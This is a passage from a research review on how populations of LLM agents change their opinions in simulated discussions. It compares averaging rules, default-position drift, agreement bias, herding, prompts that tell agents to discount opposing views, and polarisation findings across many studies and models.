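The researchers conclude that the results are largely consistent with the Friedkin–Johnsen model for every system except Mistral Large. The agents gave their starting opinions an average weight between 0.02 and 0.18, so they were very open to each other's views.

He and colleagues chose a question about a fictional person, Noah, so that the models' existing knowledge would have little effect. This suits a study of influence between agents, but it also removes most of the reason to expect a default position. If the models tended toward a neutral view of an unknown person, the balanced starting positions would have hidden that tendency, as in the table above. The researchers did not fit a rule with a default position. Their Friedkin–Johnsen rule was already flexible, with 25 free parameters for 95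 observed updates, and they judged its fit on the same data.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, dispute that this result holds generally. They arranged three agents in a ring, so that each saw only one neighbour's answers. Each agent received a list of symptoms, named the five diseases it considered most likely with a probability for each, and then revised its answers over five rounds. The researchers ran each of ten cases three times with each of three models.

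In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's initial estimate. No averaging rule can produce this. They therefore gave each agent a hidden *anchor*, a position of its own that keeps pulling on its answers:

next answer = current + α · (neighbour − current) + β · (anchor − current)

This is the DeGroot model when β is 0, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model when the anchor is the agent's starting answer. The hidden anchor can vary between agents, unlike the default position Probine and colleagues describe.

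A rule with more parameters almost always fits the data it was fitted to better, so the researchers tested whether parameters fitted to two runs could predict a third. The table gives the share of variance in the agents' changes that each rule explained. A negative value means the rule did worse than predicting the average change every time.

| Model | Runs that left the starting range by more than 0.10 | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
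|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

Only Llama's results clearly required the hidden anchor to explain them. The pull was about equally strong in all three models, but Llama's anchors were usually far outside the range of the first answers, while the other two models' anchors were close to it. The size of the difference between models also depends on how far outside that range a run must go to count as leaving it. With a threshold of 0.02, all three models left the range in about 75% of runs.

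These results conflict less with those of He and colleagues than they seem to. In the diagnosis task, the researchers assigned no starting opinions, so the agents began with the model's own answers. An agent that starts at its default position and returns to it looks the same as one that stubbornly holds to its starting opinion. The Friedkin–Johnsen model can therefore do well when the language model has no strong default, as with Noah, or when the agents start at its default, as the Qwen and gpt-oss agents may have done.

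Llama's rising confidence has another possible explanation. An agent that thinks COVID is 60% likely may become more confident when another agent gives the same diagnosis for different reasons. The discussion would then move its estimate outside the starting range without any hidden belief. Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchors from the answers alone and acknowledge that these anchors may not correspond to anything inside the model.

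Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, also found that agents sometimes moved outside the range of opinions they could see. Eight small open models took part in 73,080 controlled exchanges about true, false and other claims. Some agents moved away from the opinion they heard. Bounded confidence can't explain this, because it only limits which opinions an agent averages.

Dhayalkar then used the measured updates to simulate 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the populations became confident that false claims were true, whatever the shape of the network. This happened because each exchange shifted beliefs slightly in the same direction. If each step raises the average belief by 0.01, it climbs from 0.30 to 1 in 70 steps. A constant shift like this continues until the average reaches the end of the scale, whereas a pull to b weakens as the group approaches b and can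 leave it at a moderate opinion.

### Testing different starting opinions

A single discussion often can't show whether the agents averaged their opinions or returned to a default. The table of invented camps suggests a better test: repeating the discussion with different starting means. If the agents only average, with equal influence, the group's final mean equals its starting mean. If they only return to the default, the final mean is the same every time.

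Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, turns this into a measurement. In the notation used above, the formula is

final mean = (1 − k) · starting mean + k · b, with k = d / (1 − a)

A line through the results of many runs has a slope of 1 − k. A slope near 1 indicates averaging, rather than the pull toward a default position indicated by a slope near 0. In the example with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, k is 0.4 and the slope is 0.6. If every agent started at −1, the group would end at −0.44, outside its starting range.

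Yang ran the test with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a scale from 0 to 100. On remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, agents run on all four models averaged their opinions, and the final group means were within 1.5 points of the starting means on average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended 46 points lower than they started, and DeepSeek groups ended 18 points lower, while Gemini agents still averaged their opinions. Yang therefore argues that the drift to scientific consensus reported by Chuang and colleagues mixes two processes and varies in strength between models.

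In the flat-Earth test, the default is at the bottom of the scale, where opinions can't fall any further, and this limit could affect the slope. Yang therefore also used questions with answers in the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71). Groups that started at 15 had to rise to reach the right answer, and those that started at 90 had to fall. The slope was 0.00 for Qwen 3.7 Max, 0.07 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, so these groups ended near the same answer wherever they began. For DeepSeek and Gemini it was 1.01, so their groups ended near their starting average even when it was wrong.

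These results suggest that a strong default position is less universal than the experiments with small models indicated. But Yang's agents expressed their opinions as numbers, which makes averaging easy, and the groups had only six to ten members. Researchers should repeat the test with written arguments on the topics where Probine and colleagues found a strong pull.

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, the most recent comparison of update rules, also suggests that models differ. It fitted several rules to discussions about subsidies for electric cars. The Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted best for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, a pull to a common position fitted best in four of five runs, with b at −0.29, which is mildly against subsidies. For Claude Sonnet 5, the best-fitting rule pushed agents towards the two ends of the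 scale.

On a second topic, a four-day working week, the best-fitting rule changed to the Friedkin–Johnsen model for Sonnet and to the rule that pushes agents apart for Gemini, so the best-fitting rule is not a fixed property of a model. Every group in the main comparison started with the same set of opinions, evenly spaced from −0.8 to +0.8, so the experiment could not test whether the final mean follows the starting mean. Because the starting opinions average 0, movement toward a default position near 0 would be hard to distinguish from compromise.

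## Why agents accept agreement more readily than disagreement

A simulated population can gather on one side of an issue even if the model has no default position on it. This happens if agents more often move towards speakers who endorse the statement under discussion than towards speakers who reject it.

Suppose every agent either supports or opposes a statement, and in each round every agent listens to one other random agent. An opponent who hears a supporter changes sides with probability p, and a supporter who hears an opponent changes sides with probability q. If s is the share of supporters, then on average

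next s = s + s(1 − s)(p − q)

Opponents hear supporters exactly as often as supporters hear opponents, so only the difference between p and q matters. In the table, opinion starts evenly split.

| Opponents who accept a supporter's view (p) | Supporters who accept an opponent's view (q) | Supporters after 5 rounds | Supporters after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 90% | 99% |
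| 90% | 70% | 74% | 89% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 1% |

Even when agents are very open to opposing views, as in the third row, the number of opponents falls. But if everyone opposes the statement at the start, nothing changes, because nobody hears a supporter. A default position in favour of the statement would shift even that population towards support.

### The Ship of Theseus

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. They chose this puzzle because it has no factual answer for the models to drift towards. The agents, all played by either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, each held one of seven opinions from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

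In each conversation, one random agent argued for its opinion and another replied that it accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. Only the listener's opinion could change, by one step at a time. Each run had 30 rounds of 140 conversations. The researchers tried three starting distributions:

- balanced, with 20 agents at each opinion
- polarised, with about half the agents at each extreme
- unbalanced, with 101 agents at "strongly disagree", 20 at "disagree" and 19 at "mildly disagree"

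They also used two versions of the statement, one ending with the claim that the ship is still the same and the other with the claim that it is completely different. With both models, populations that started balanced or polarised ended up agreeing with whichever version they discussed. When the starting opinions were unbalanced, Mistral agents still moved to agreement, but Llama agents stayed in disagreement.

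In a revised version of the paper, Cau and colleagues ran each simulation ten times and found another exception. When Llama agents started from the balanced distribution and discussed the claim that the ship is different, most ended at "mildly disagree".

In the revised version's runs from a balanced start, Mistral agents on average accepted an argument more than 60% of the time if the speaker agreed with the statement more than they did, but as little as 20% of the time if the speaker agreed less. Neutral Mistral agents discussing the "same ship" version took a step towards agreement in 71% of their conversations and a step towards disagreement in 7%. Llama agents had a weaker preference and accepted most views. In the first version's polarised runs, they accepted agreeing opinions almost every time, but their acceptance of disagreeing ones ranged from 28% to 98%, depending on the two agents'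 opinions.

### Selective agreement and sycophancy

*Sycophancy* usually means a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe. In a simulated debate, a sycophantic listener would accept the speaker's view whether it was for or against the statement. Cau and Pansanella (2025) argue in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, the journal version of the ship study, that their listeners instead preferred views more favourable to the statement. The listeners also did not follow bounded confidence, since they often accepted views far from their own.

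The difference in acceptance rates is good evidence for this, at least for Mistral. The researchers also make a weaker argument. They simulated simple agents that accept every view, and most of them ended at "strongly disagree". The language model agents never did this, so the researchers concluded that sycophancy was not the cause.

But agents who accept everything favour neither side, so from a balanced start they should meet near the middle. *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) gives an update rule that could explain the strange result. If the speaker and listener already hold the same opinion, accepting moves the listener one step down the scale and rejecting moves it one step up. Under this rule, agents who accept everything drift to "strongly disagree" and agents who reject everything drift to "strongly agree". The 2025 researchers report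 these two outcomes for their simple agents, so they probably used the same rule. If so, the comparison reflects a quirk of the rule and does not test sycophancy. The quirk could also have pushed Llama's agents, who accepted most views, towards "strongly disagree".

Under the same rule, a listener who rejects an argument moves one step away from the speaker's position. This may be how Mistral agents came to agree with the statement from the unbalanced start, where nobody agreed with it at first. A mild opponent who rejects a strong opponent's argument becomes neutral without hearing from a supporter.

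Cau and Pansanella also report that logical fallacies helped to change opinions. An automatic classifier found fallacies in about a fifth of the speakers' arguments. Llama listeners changed their opinion after 65 to 79% of these arguments, and Mistral listeners after 54 to 61%. But these agents often changed their opinions anyway, so without a comparison with sound arguments, the figures don't show that the fallacies themselves were persuasive.

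### Reversing the statement

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) separates a model's own opinion from sycophancy by having it talk to users who agree, disagree or are neutral. The study counts a verdict that changes to match the user as sycophancy, and one that stays the same as the model's opinion. But a model that endorses any statement put to it would also give all three users the same verdict. Researchers have to test the reversed statement too, to find out whether the model holds the view.

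Suppose opinions run from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), and a group's final mean is m₁ with the original statement and m₂ with its opposite. Then

view on the topic = (m₁ − m₂) / 2

preference for agreement = (m₁ + m₂) / 2

A group that ends at +2 on both versions has no view on the topic and a preference for agreement of 2. Mistral's agents came close to this. In the revised results from the balanced start, Llama's agents ended between "mildly agree" and "agree" (about +1.5) when the statement was that the ship is the same, and near −1 when it was that the ship is different. They therefore had a view of 1.25 and a preference for agreement of only 0.25. They seem to have had a default position that the ship is the same, even though the researchers chose the puzzle to avoid default positions.

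This calculation is rough, partly because the two statements are not exact opposites. Someone who thinks the ship has changed a little can reject both "still the same" and "completely different", which would make the preference for agreement look smaller than it is. Brockers and colleagues used direct negations, which avoid this problem, and found that agreement bias varied between models.

### Agreement drift in networks

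Cau, Failla and Rossetti use *agreement drift* to mean agents' tendency to move more readily towards endorsing a statement than towards rejecting it. They distinguish it from sycophancy because it has a fixed direction and doesn't depend on pleasing a user. They placed 100 agents, simulated mainly with Llama 3.1, in networks with a few well-connected hubs. Each agent started at "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". They varied the sizes of the two camps and the network's homophily, here meaning how strongly agents prefer links to their own camp.

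When the camps were equal in size, the population moved to agreement within 20 to 40 rounds at every level of homophily except the highest. At that level, agents hardly ever met anyone from the other camp, and both camps survived. A 30% minority that disagreed with the statement disappeared in 20 to 30 rounds, but when the 30% minority was the side that agreed, disagreement remained the dominant opinion.

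Cau, Failla and Rossetti suggest that a large disagreeing majority limits contact with supporters. This can't be the whole explanation, because swapping the camps' opinions leaves the number of conversations between them unchanged, at least at first. The seven-point scale offers a better one. Agents move one step at a time, so an agent on its way from one camp to the other can be pulled back. Its average movement per conversation is

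s · p − (1 − s) · q

where s is again the share of supporters, and p and q are now the chances of accepting a supporter and an opponent. The agent moves towards agreement only if s is greater than q / (p + q). If p is 60% and q is 20%, supporters need more than 25% of the population. If q is 30%, they need more than a third, and a 30% minority will lose. In the two-position example at the start of this section, a single conversation was enough to change sides, so even a tiny minority of supporters would eventually have won.

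The network study has a more serious problem. Its researchers swapped the camps but never changed the wording of the claim, which was always that the ship is still the same. Agreement drift in these runs could therefore be a default position on the ship, like the one Llama 3 appeared to have in the earlier study. The researchers also used only one network for each setting and acknowledge that they did not test a version without the step away after a rejection.

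### When agents prefer to say no

Agents sometimes favour a side other than agreement. Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, had groups of 18 agents discuss whether an item should receive full, partial or no funding, with a second item competing for the money. In each of 90 rounds, two random agents saw each other's opinions and wrote new ones. The item was either "Thing A", affordable housing or destructive bombs. The table gives the average final percentages for full, partial and no funding over 20 simulations.

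| Model and item | Start: a third each | Start: half full, half none | Start: 16 of 18 full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, Thing A | 0 / 97 / 3 | 3 / 82 / 16 | 7 / 93 / 0 |
| Llama 3 70B, housing | 1 / 97 / 2 | 4 / 83 / 13 | 14 / 85 / 1 |
| Llama 3 70B, bombs | 1 / 66 / 33 | 3 / 35 / 62 | 2 / 15 / 83 |
| Mistral 7B, Thing A | 1 / 8 / 91 | 1 / 2 / 97 | 1 / 4 / 96 |
| Mistral 7B, housing | 6 / 64 / 30 | 1 / 21 / 78 | 29 / 32 / 39 |
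| Mistral 7B, bombs | 1 / 10 / 89 | 0 / 1 / 99 | 4 / 11 / 85 |

Llama's agents usually compromised on partial funding, except when the money was for bombs. But two thirds of them still ended up in favour of some funding for bombs when equal numbers of agents started in each of the three positions. When 16 of the 18 agents started out wanting to fund the bombs fully, only 17% wanted any funding at the end. Support for the bombs survived best when many agents started out wanting partial funding.

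Mistral's agents mostly ended at no funding for "Thing A", even when nearly all of them had started at full funding. This category includes answers that named no amount, which most of Mistral's agents ended up giving, so they were largely evading the question rather than opposing funding. Cisneros-Velarde also found that agents who had assigned no funding tended to keep that opinion after meeting someone who wanted to fund the item, which suggests an asymmetry in favour of "no" in what agents accept.

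The answer format also affected the final opinions. When agents chose from three options instead of writing freely, most populations agreed on partial funding, and none of the agents discussing bombs ended at no funding. Memory sometimes slowed the collapse. When 16 of 18 Llama agents started at full funding for "Thing A", 28% still held that position at the end if they could see their own past opinions, compared with 7% if they could not.

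The models in these experiments are now old, and most were small. A preference for agreement in Mistral 7B is weak evidence about current models, especially since Braun found the opposite tendency in English. Yang's results with newer models on ordinary topics are also evidence against a strong pull in one direction, at least when agents exchange numbers instead of arguments. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* describes the evidence on how such populations converge as largely qualitative and notes the lack of matched comparisons between models. A useful comparison would measure acceptance rates in current models, using the same debate rules and both versions of each statement.

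### Following the majority

Agents who can see earlier answers may also join whichever side is ahead, even if that side rejects the statement. This *herding* can turn a small lead into a large one. In the second row of this section's first table, the asymmetry alone turns an even split into 60–40 after one round. Agents who saw that result might then join the majority.

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, tested the effect of earlier answers separately from that of personas. The *spiral of silence* is the theory that people with minority views keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes the majority seem larger than it is. The researchers gave agents a history of earlier opinions, a persona, both or neither. With personas alone, the agents' opinions were diverse and unrelated to each other, as one would expect from respondents prompted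 separately. With history alone, agents stayed close to the earlier opinions. With both, the majority came to dominate, as the theory predicts for people. Visible history was therefore necessary for the spiral in these simulations, and personas did not prevent it.

Herding and agreement drift can push agents' opinions in opposite directions. When Cau, Failla and Rossetti told Llama agents how opinion was divided among their neighbours, a disagreeing majority of 70% shifted towards agreement, contrary to what herding would predict, while a disagreeing majority of 90% grew.

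Larger models may be more prone to herding than smaller ones. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment in which agents chose between two equally good options and each updated their choice about ten times. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents always reached full agreement, while groups of the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The agents had no statement to endorse and no correct answer to find, so neither agreement bias nor factual knowledge can explain the consensus.

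## What keeps a simulated population divided

Simulated agents can stay divided if they distrust opposing views, if they hear mostly from their own side, or if the model that simulates them rarely changes its answers. Researchers control these conditions through the prompt, the rules about who hears whom, and the choice of model. Lasting division in a simulation may therefore reflect the researchers' decisions more than the way people argue.

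### Instructions to discount opposing views

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs and discount information that contradicts them. Chuang and colleagues tested whether telling agents to have this bias would preserve their differences. They gave the instruction in two strengths, following an earlier mathematical model in which a stronger bias produced more varied opinions. The weak version told agents they would be "less likely to believe information that contradicts your beliefs", and the strong version told them to "completely dismiss" it.

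Groups of ten GPT-3.5 agents discussed 15 topics with known answers, from global warming to the number of wheels on a bicycle. The researchers worded each topic as both a true claim and a false one. The table gives the average standard deviation of opinions after 100 exchanges, on the scale from −2 to +2.

| Instruction | False claims, full memory | False claims, summarised memory | True claims, full memory | True claims, summarised memory |
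|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Weak | 0.87 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| Strong | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 1.65 |

The paper gives the starting spread as 1.49, calculated by dividing by nine. The final figures seem to be calculated by dividing by ten, which would make the starting spread 1.41. Without an instruction, the agents lost around half of their spread. With the strong instruction, they kept most of it on false claims, and on true claims they ended slightly further apart than they began.

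The effect of the strong instruction depends on the model. With GPT-4, on five science topics and with full memory, it raised the final spread for false claims from 0.78 to 1.50. With Vicuna-33B, an open model, it raised the spread only from 0.62 to 0.73.

More disagreement can also make a simulated population less realistic. Five of the topics were common sense, such as whether fire is hot and whether humans are born with a brain. On the true versions of these claims, agents with full memory had a final spread of 0.57 without an instruction and 1.66 with the strong instruction. A real public would be almost unanimous, so 0.57 was already too wide. The instruction preserves whatever disagreement the researchers assigned, whether or not real people disagree.

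The instruction also did not fully stop opinions from drifting toward the model's default position. The average opinion on false claims started at 0 and fell to −1.33 without the instruction and to −0.90 with the strong version.

### The same personas with six models

In the study by Chuang and colleagues, agents' opinions also tended to move towards the truth when the agents reported them ten times without talking to anyone. Researchers therefore need a control group of agents that don't talk to each other to find out how much of a change comes from discussion. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte included one in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, published in November 2026.

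The experiment used the same ten agents with each of six models. Each agent had a one-sentence persona, such as "a rural mechanic skeptical of EV practicality and cost". For 20 rounds, each agent wrote a statement about subsidies for electric cars, read everyone else's and answered the balanced six-item survey. In the control, agents answered the survey every round and could see their own past answers, but they neither wrote statements nor read any.

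The researchers also ran one version of the discussion in which agents chose whom to listen to and another in which they had group labels. The table gives the final standard deviation on a scale from −1 to +1. All populations started with a standard deviation of 0.47. For four of the models, the control figure comes from the reported difference between control and discussion.

| Model | No discussion | Everyone hears everyone | Agents choose whom to hear | Group labels |
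|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

When every agent heard all the others, the spread of opinion narrowed in all six populations. Newer models did not consistently produce more or less agreement than older ones. The final spread was more than four times as large with Claude Sonnet 5 as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but much smaller with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-4.1.

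Comparing these results with the control separates the effect of discussion from that of repeated surveys. GPT-4.1's agents kept most of their initial spread when they held discussions, but without discussion they moved further apart, to 0.60. Discussion therefore reduced their spread by 0.26 relative to the control, more than for any other model. Claude Opus 5's agents converged just as much without discussion as with it. Claude Sonnet 5's agents ended further apart after discussion than after repeated surveys alone.

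The control removed both listening and writing, so some of these differences could come from agents putting their own views into words. The study also had no human groups, so it can't show which model's final spread is most realistic.

On a second topic, a four-day working week, the models ranked similarly (rank correlation 0.83), but their final spreads covered a narrower range, from 0.11 to 0.25. When the researchers doubled the number of agents and rounds on the first topic, GPT-4.1's agents remained divided if they had group labels or chose whom to hear. The other four models in this test, including Sonnet 5, moved towards consensus.

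### Committed personas

The personas in this comparison had opinions but no strong commitment to them. In a further test, the researchers used five firm supporters of subsidies, such as a "climate scientist convinced rapid EV subsidies are a moral necessity", and five firm opponents.

| Model | Final spread without discussion | Final spread with discussion | Agents still on their original side after discussion |
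|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent kept its side with all five models, so the personas worked when nobody challenged them. Some personas stopped working once the agents held discussions. Half of the Opus agents moved by more than 0.5, and 20% crossed to the other side. The others that didn't keep their side probably ended exactly at the midpoint.

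GPT-4.1's supporters moved in the other direction, from an average of +0.67 to +0.91. The final spread was even larger without discussion, so the model was probably drifting towards the extremes on its own, rather than because supporters were radicalising each other, and the other camp was probably limiting that drift.

Running only Gemini would suggest that committed opponents never give way, while running only Opus would suggest that they often do. Even where the camps survive, the population may not resemble a real public. A group of five firm supporters and five firm opponents has no one in the middle, so a stable division may only reflect a stereotyped split that the researchers built in.

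### Group labels

In the simulations with group labels in the first table, each agent received a label that matched its starting opinion, read a description of each group's position and gave its own group's views more weight. Agents could also change groups. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues describe this setup as the strongest way to keep opinions apart, and report that it made GPT-4.1's agents polarise.

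With labels, the spread of opinion among GPT-4.1's agents rose from 0.47 to 0.58, but it reached 0.60 with no labels and no discussion. The labels may therefore have kept the other side from moderating the agents' opinions, without pushing the groups apart. The two Claude models from the latest generation give better evidence that labels have an effect of their own. Sonnet 5's spread stayed at 0.47 with labels but fell to 0.27 without discussion, and Opus 5's was 0.26 with labels and 0.14 without discussion.

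Because the labels came together with an instruction to favour one's own group, the experiment can't show whether a label alone would be enough.

### Choosing whom to hear

When the agents could choose whom to listen to, they read everyone's statements, named the agents they took seriously and then heard only from those. They never saw each other's scores. The researchers measured homophily as the average opinion distance between an agent and those it ignored, minus the average distance between it and those it kept. A positive value means that agents preferred others with opinions closer to their own.

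Homophily was 0.49 for GPT-4.1, 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.17 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and about 0 for the other three models. GPT-4.1's agents therefore built their own echo chambers, and their final spread rose from 0.34 to 0.44. Sonnet 5's agents also preferred like-minded company, but they ended slightly closer together than when everyone heard everyone. Listening mostly to one's own side doesn't preserve disagreement if both sides become more moderate. It has a stronger effect when the two sides are almost completely separated, as in the network study by Cau, Failla and Rossetti, where both camps survived only at the highest level of homophily.

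Two more extreme versions did not polarise any population. In one, agents kept only the most convincing person, and in the other, they were told to interpret arguments in favour of their own side. When all the agents started at 0 with personas that favoured neither side, the spread after 30 rounds was only 0.03, whether or not agents chose whom to hear. In these experiments, selective listening could preserve an existing disagreement but never created one.

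### Reports of polarisation without instructions

Other researchers have reported that agents polarise on their own. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents who discussed party politics, gun control or an abortion ban. The agents had no demographic details and could gain or drop contacts. At the start, 40% were neutral and the rest were spread over both sides, most of them close to the middle. By the end, only 22.5% were neutral on party politics, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control.

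No prompt told the agents to become extreme or to distrust the other side, so this is a less predictable result than the one Chuang and colleagues got from their strong instruction. But the set-up contained several things that could make neutrality hard to maintain:

- The prompts told each agent to assume it was "someone who cares about" the issue, whereas many neutral people in a real public are neutral because they don't care.
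- Agents had to write messages to persuade others of their opinion.
- When deciding whether to keep a contact, an agent considered whether it would "enjoy" sharing its thoughts with that person. Contact within the same camp rose until it made up 48 to 88% of all interactions.

The last feature resembles the selective listening in the electric car study. Agents who heard from more extreme members of their own camp tended to become more extreme, and contact with opponents sometimes had the same effect.

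The first simulations also leaned left. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents who already agreed with each other. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched sides after one conversation, but left-leaning agents did not. The researchers then had the model check whether each change of opinion was plausible, given the agent's earlier view and the messages it had received. Over 60% of opinion updates failed this check at first. After a failure, the agent had to try again, and after too many failures it skipped that step.

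With the check, the two camps were about equal in size. Piao and colleagues conclude that the polarisation came from interaction and not from the model's bias. The agents also polarised without the check, so the check can't have caused the polarisation. But it probably made agents more stubborn, because a switch to the other side would often seem implausible, so it helps explain the balanced outcome. A control without any messages would better test the role of interaction, since GPT-4.1's agents in the later study moved apart without hearing from anyone.

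Piao and colleagues compared their results with real data, which many such studies don't do. The shares of left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning agents differed from those on Twitter by an average of 0.21, less than the 0.45 difference between the human datasets they collected. This is an easy test to pass, because the share of neutral opinions in the human data ranged from 3% among political blogs to 43% on Reddit, and very different simulations could all fall within that range. In the American National Election Studies, about a third of people were in the middle on party and ideology. Twitter users and political bloggers are more politically engaged than the general public, so a simulation of people who all care about politics should be compared with them rather than with a whole country.

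#### Networks that filter opinions

In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with much more disagreement. They placed 50 GPT-4o-mini agents in a network and spread their starting beliefs evenly across a scale from −2 to +2. Each agent's persona included its starting belief, age, gender, education level and personality traits. A simulated recommendation system showed agents only the views of neighbours within two points of their own, so a strong supporter could see neutral agents' views but never an opponent's.

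After 30 days, the variance of opinions had risen by 0.58 in two types of network that resemble real social networks, and by 0.94 in a random network. The highest possible variance on this scale is 4. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted a fall of about 0.2 in each case. The filter alone does not explain the increase well, because a strong supporter who averages the opinions of neutral and mildly supportive neighbours becomes more moderate. The researchers also report that echo chambers formed without the recommendation system. So the language model probably made some agents more extreme, which simple averaging does not do.

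Echo chambers don't explain the whole increase either. It was largest in the random network, where neighbours came to disagree more and Wang and colleagues found no clear echo chambers. They chose a topic that left room for diverse views, so the result may not extend to topics on which the model has a strong default position.

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) repeated the simulation and averaged five runs with current versions of the model. The numbers differed from the published ones, even with the original code, but the general pattern was the same. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) also reported that agents moved to extreme positions in echo chambers.

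These findings are consistent with the result that neutral populations stay neutral, because both Piao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues assigned disagreement at the start. But they conflict with the narrowing that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found in all six of their models when everyone heard everyone. The studies used different models, topics, networks and prompts, any of which could explain the conflict. Researchers could narrow down the cause by repeating Piao and colleagues' simulation with current models and changing one feature at a time, starting with the instruction to care about the issue.

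### When the prompt contains the result

If agents keep disagreeing after researchers tell them to dismiss opposing views, this may show only that the model follows instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) makes this objection more generally. Its "Minimal-Control" principle is that a prompt should describe the situation and the possible actions without telling agents to show the behaviour under study.

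The researchers reviewed 576 simulation studies and used six language models to check the prompts for unnecessary steering. The models found it in 50.6% of cases. This figure is a rough estimate because the models agreed only moderately with human judgements on a sample of 33 simulations. They also too readily flagged ordinary personality traits, which the human experts considered necessary for a diverse population.

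The researchers then reran a simulation of how fake news spreads, but removed a line from the prompt that told agents to be more inclined to believe information that matched their existing beliefs. The share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%. The instruction had a large effect, so the original result can't be evidence that agents develop confirmation bias by themselves. But the prompt did not fully determine the outcome, because agents who distrust whatever contradicts their beliefs could also have continued to reject the news.

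Even without such instructions, a result may not be spontaneous. Given the prompts from the reviewed studies, the six models correctly identified the experiment's purpose 65% of the time. An agent that identifies an echo-chamber experiment might become more extreme because its training data describes people doing so in echo chambers.

#### Why the instruction can still be useful

Classical models such as bounded confidence also contain rules of this kind, to show what follows from them. The experiment by Chuang and colleagues can be defended in the same way, as a test of what happens if people dismiss contrary information. *The PIMMUR Principles* accepts this kind of question. For example, it allows researchers to give agents selfish personalities to study how selfish people behave in a game.

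This defence justifies a conditional claim, but not a claim about how divided a real group would remain. It also leaves out a difference between equations and prompts. An equation sets the strength of the bias with a number that means the same thing in every run, whereas the strength of "completely dismiss" in a prompt depends on the model, as the results for GPT-4 and Vicuna showed.

How much agents discount opposing views matters a great deal. Suppose there are two equal camps, and each agent hears one random agent per round. Messages from its own camp don't change its view. When it hears an opponent, it moves 10% of the way towards the opponent's view if it gives that view full weight, 5% if it gives it half weight, and so on in proportion.

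| Weight given to opposing views | Average gap between the camps after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12% of the original gap |
| 50% | 36% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 0% | 100% |

A researcher can produce anything from near-consensus to permanent division by choosing the weight. If the researcher adjusted the instruction until the simulation matched the spread of opinion in a real group, the match is therefore not evidence for the simulation.

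The instruction would be legitimate in a simulation of real people if its strength came from human data. Researchers could measure people's opinions before and after they read arguments for and against their own position. If people moved a third as far towards opposing arguments as towards supportive ones, the researchers could adjust the instruction until agents showed the same ratio with the same arguments. They would have to do this separately for each model and check the ratio on topics not used in the adjustment. After that, they would let the agents talk to each other and compare the final distribution of opinion with that of a human group. Some systems avoid the wording problem by keeping the weight in an equation outside the language model, but researchers still need a basis for its value.

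People differ in how much they discount opposing views. If every agent discounted them by the same average amount, the population would have no unusually stubborn or open-minded members.

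## How simulated groups compare with human groups

People who discuss an issue also tend to converge, so a narrowing spread of opinion is a fault in a simulation only if human groups narrow less. One indication of how much they narrow comes from *deliberative polls*, in which a sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in moderated groups and answers the survey again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in an American poll of this kind. When people instead discussed the same questions with a language model, the standard deviation rose by 0.11, so the direction of the change depends on the kind of conversation.

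### Four-person discussions

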